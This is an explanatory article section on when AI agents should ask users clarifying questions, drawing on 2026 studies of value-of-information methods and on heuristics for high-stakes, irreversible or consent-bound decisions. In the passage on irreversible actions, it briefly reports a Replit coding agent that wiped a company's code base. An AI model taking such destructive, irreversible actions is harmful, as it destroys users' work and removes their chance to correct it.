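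*CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to recognise when a question is worth asking. It compares asking about something specific, such as a travel date or budget, with letting the agent continue as usual, including any questions it would ask later, and credits the question only for what it adds. This credit has to be recalculated during training because a question that helped an early version of the agent may add little once the agent has improved.

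Other methods apply the value-of-information rule without training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list several things the user might mean and estimate how likely each one is. The model then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, works out how much the answers could improve its actions, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

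Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this method on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences like non-dairy milk. When the agent had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An agent trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than the new method, so more questions didn't guarantee a better result. All the users were simulated, and the researchers say testing with real people is an important next step.

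They also found that letting a model think longer doesn't make it ask more sensibly. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for very little clarification when set to think longer. The models seem to have spent the extra effort composing an answer instead of checking what the user meant.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with a fixed penalty for every question. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a set number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough, both tuned for each task.

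The exceptions came when each question carried a large penalty. In one set of games, the method scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should never do worse on average than one that never asks, since it would ask only when it expected to gain. The model had probably overestimated what its questions would achieve.

These studies measure user effort in different ways. M R and colleagues recorded real people's answers, words and time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues counted questions and corrections, and in one test also penalized messages that exceeded a word limit. Dong and colleagues chose the penalty themselves, and acknowledge that modelling mental effort accurately remains an open problem. None of these measures shows whether people would find the agent annoying after a month.

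### Asking despite being confident

The agent in the worked example had no reason to ask once it was 94% sure, because the stakes were modest, there was only one decision to make, and the agent had estimated its own certainty accurately. For several kinds of decision, an agent should ask even when it is that sure or surer.

**A mistake would do a lot of harm.** If a wrong choice loses 10 instead of earning nothing, asking when 94% sure gains 0.63, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. Dong and colleagues saw this in their tests, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped.

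**The user can't undo the action.** An agent should usually ask before it deletes files or sends an email. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a coding agent from Replit that wiped a company's code base. Acting first is usually better when the user will notice a mistake in time and can correct it as easily as answering a question, because the user then has to respond only when the agent is wrong. For example, if an answer or a correction takes 0.1 units of effort and the agent is 70% confident, acting first takes the user 0.03 units on average, compared with 0.1 for asking. In one of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, their agent asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall when users could correct it.

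**The answer will apply many times.** At 94% confidence, an answer is worth 0.06 if it settles a choice once and 0.11 if it settles the same choice twice. Even when the agent is nearly certain, it can therefore be worth asking whether the cook is allergic to nuts, or asking about cheese if the cook makes pizza every Friday.

**The decision belongs to the user.** Before an agent shares someone's contacts or spends their money, it needs their permission, not just a good guess about their answer. The worked example leaves this out because it counts only whether the agent chose correctly. A designer could add a penalty for acting without consent, or require the agent to ask first.

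**The agent has reason to doubt its own confidence.** Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. An agent also has reason for doubt when most of its evidence comes from one kind of signal, or when the user's situation has recently changed.

People may approve a familiar prompt without reading it, so an agent should rarely ask for confirmation, and when it does, it should say exactly what it is about to do. "Permanently delete 214 photos?" gives a hurried user a better chance of noticing a mistake than "Continue?"
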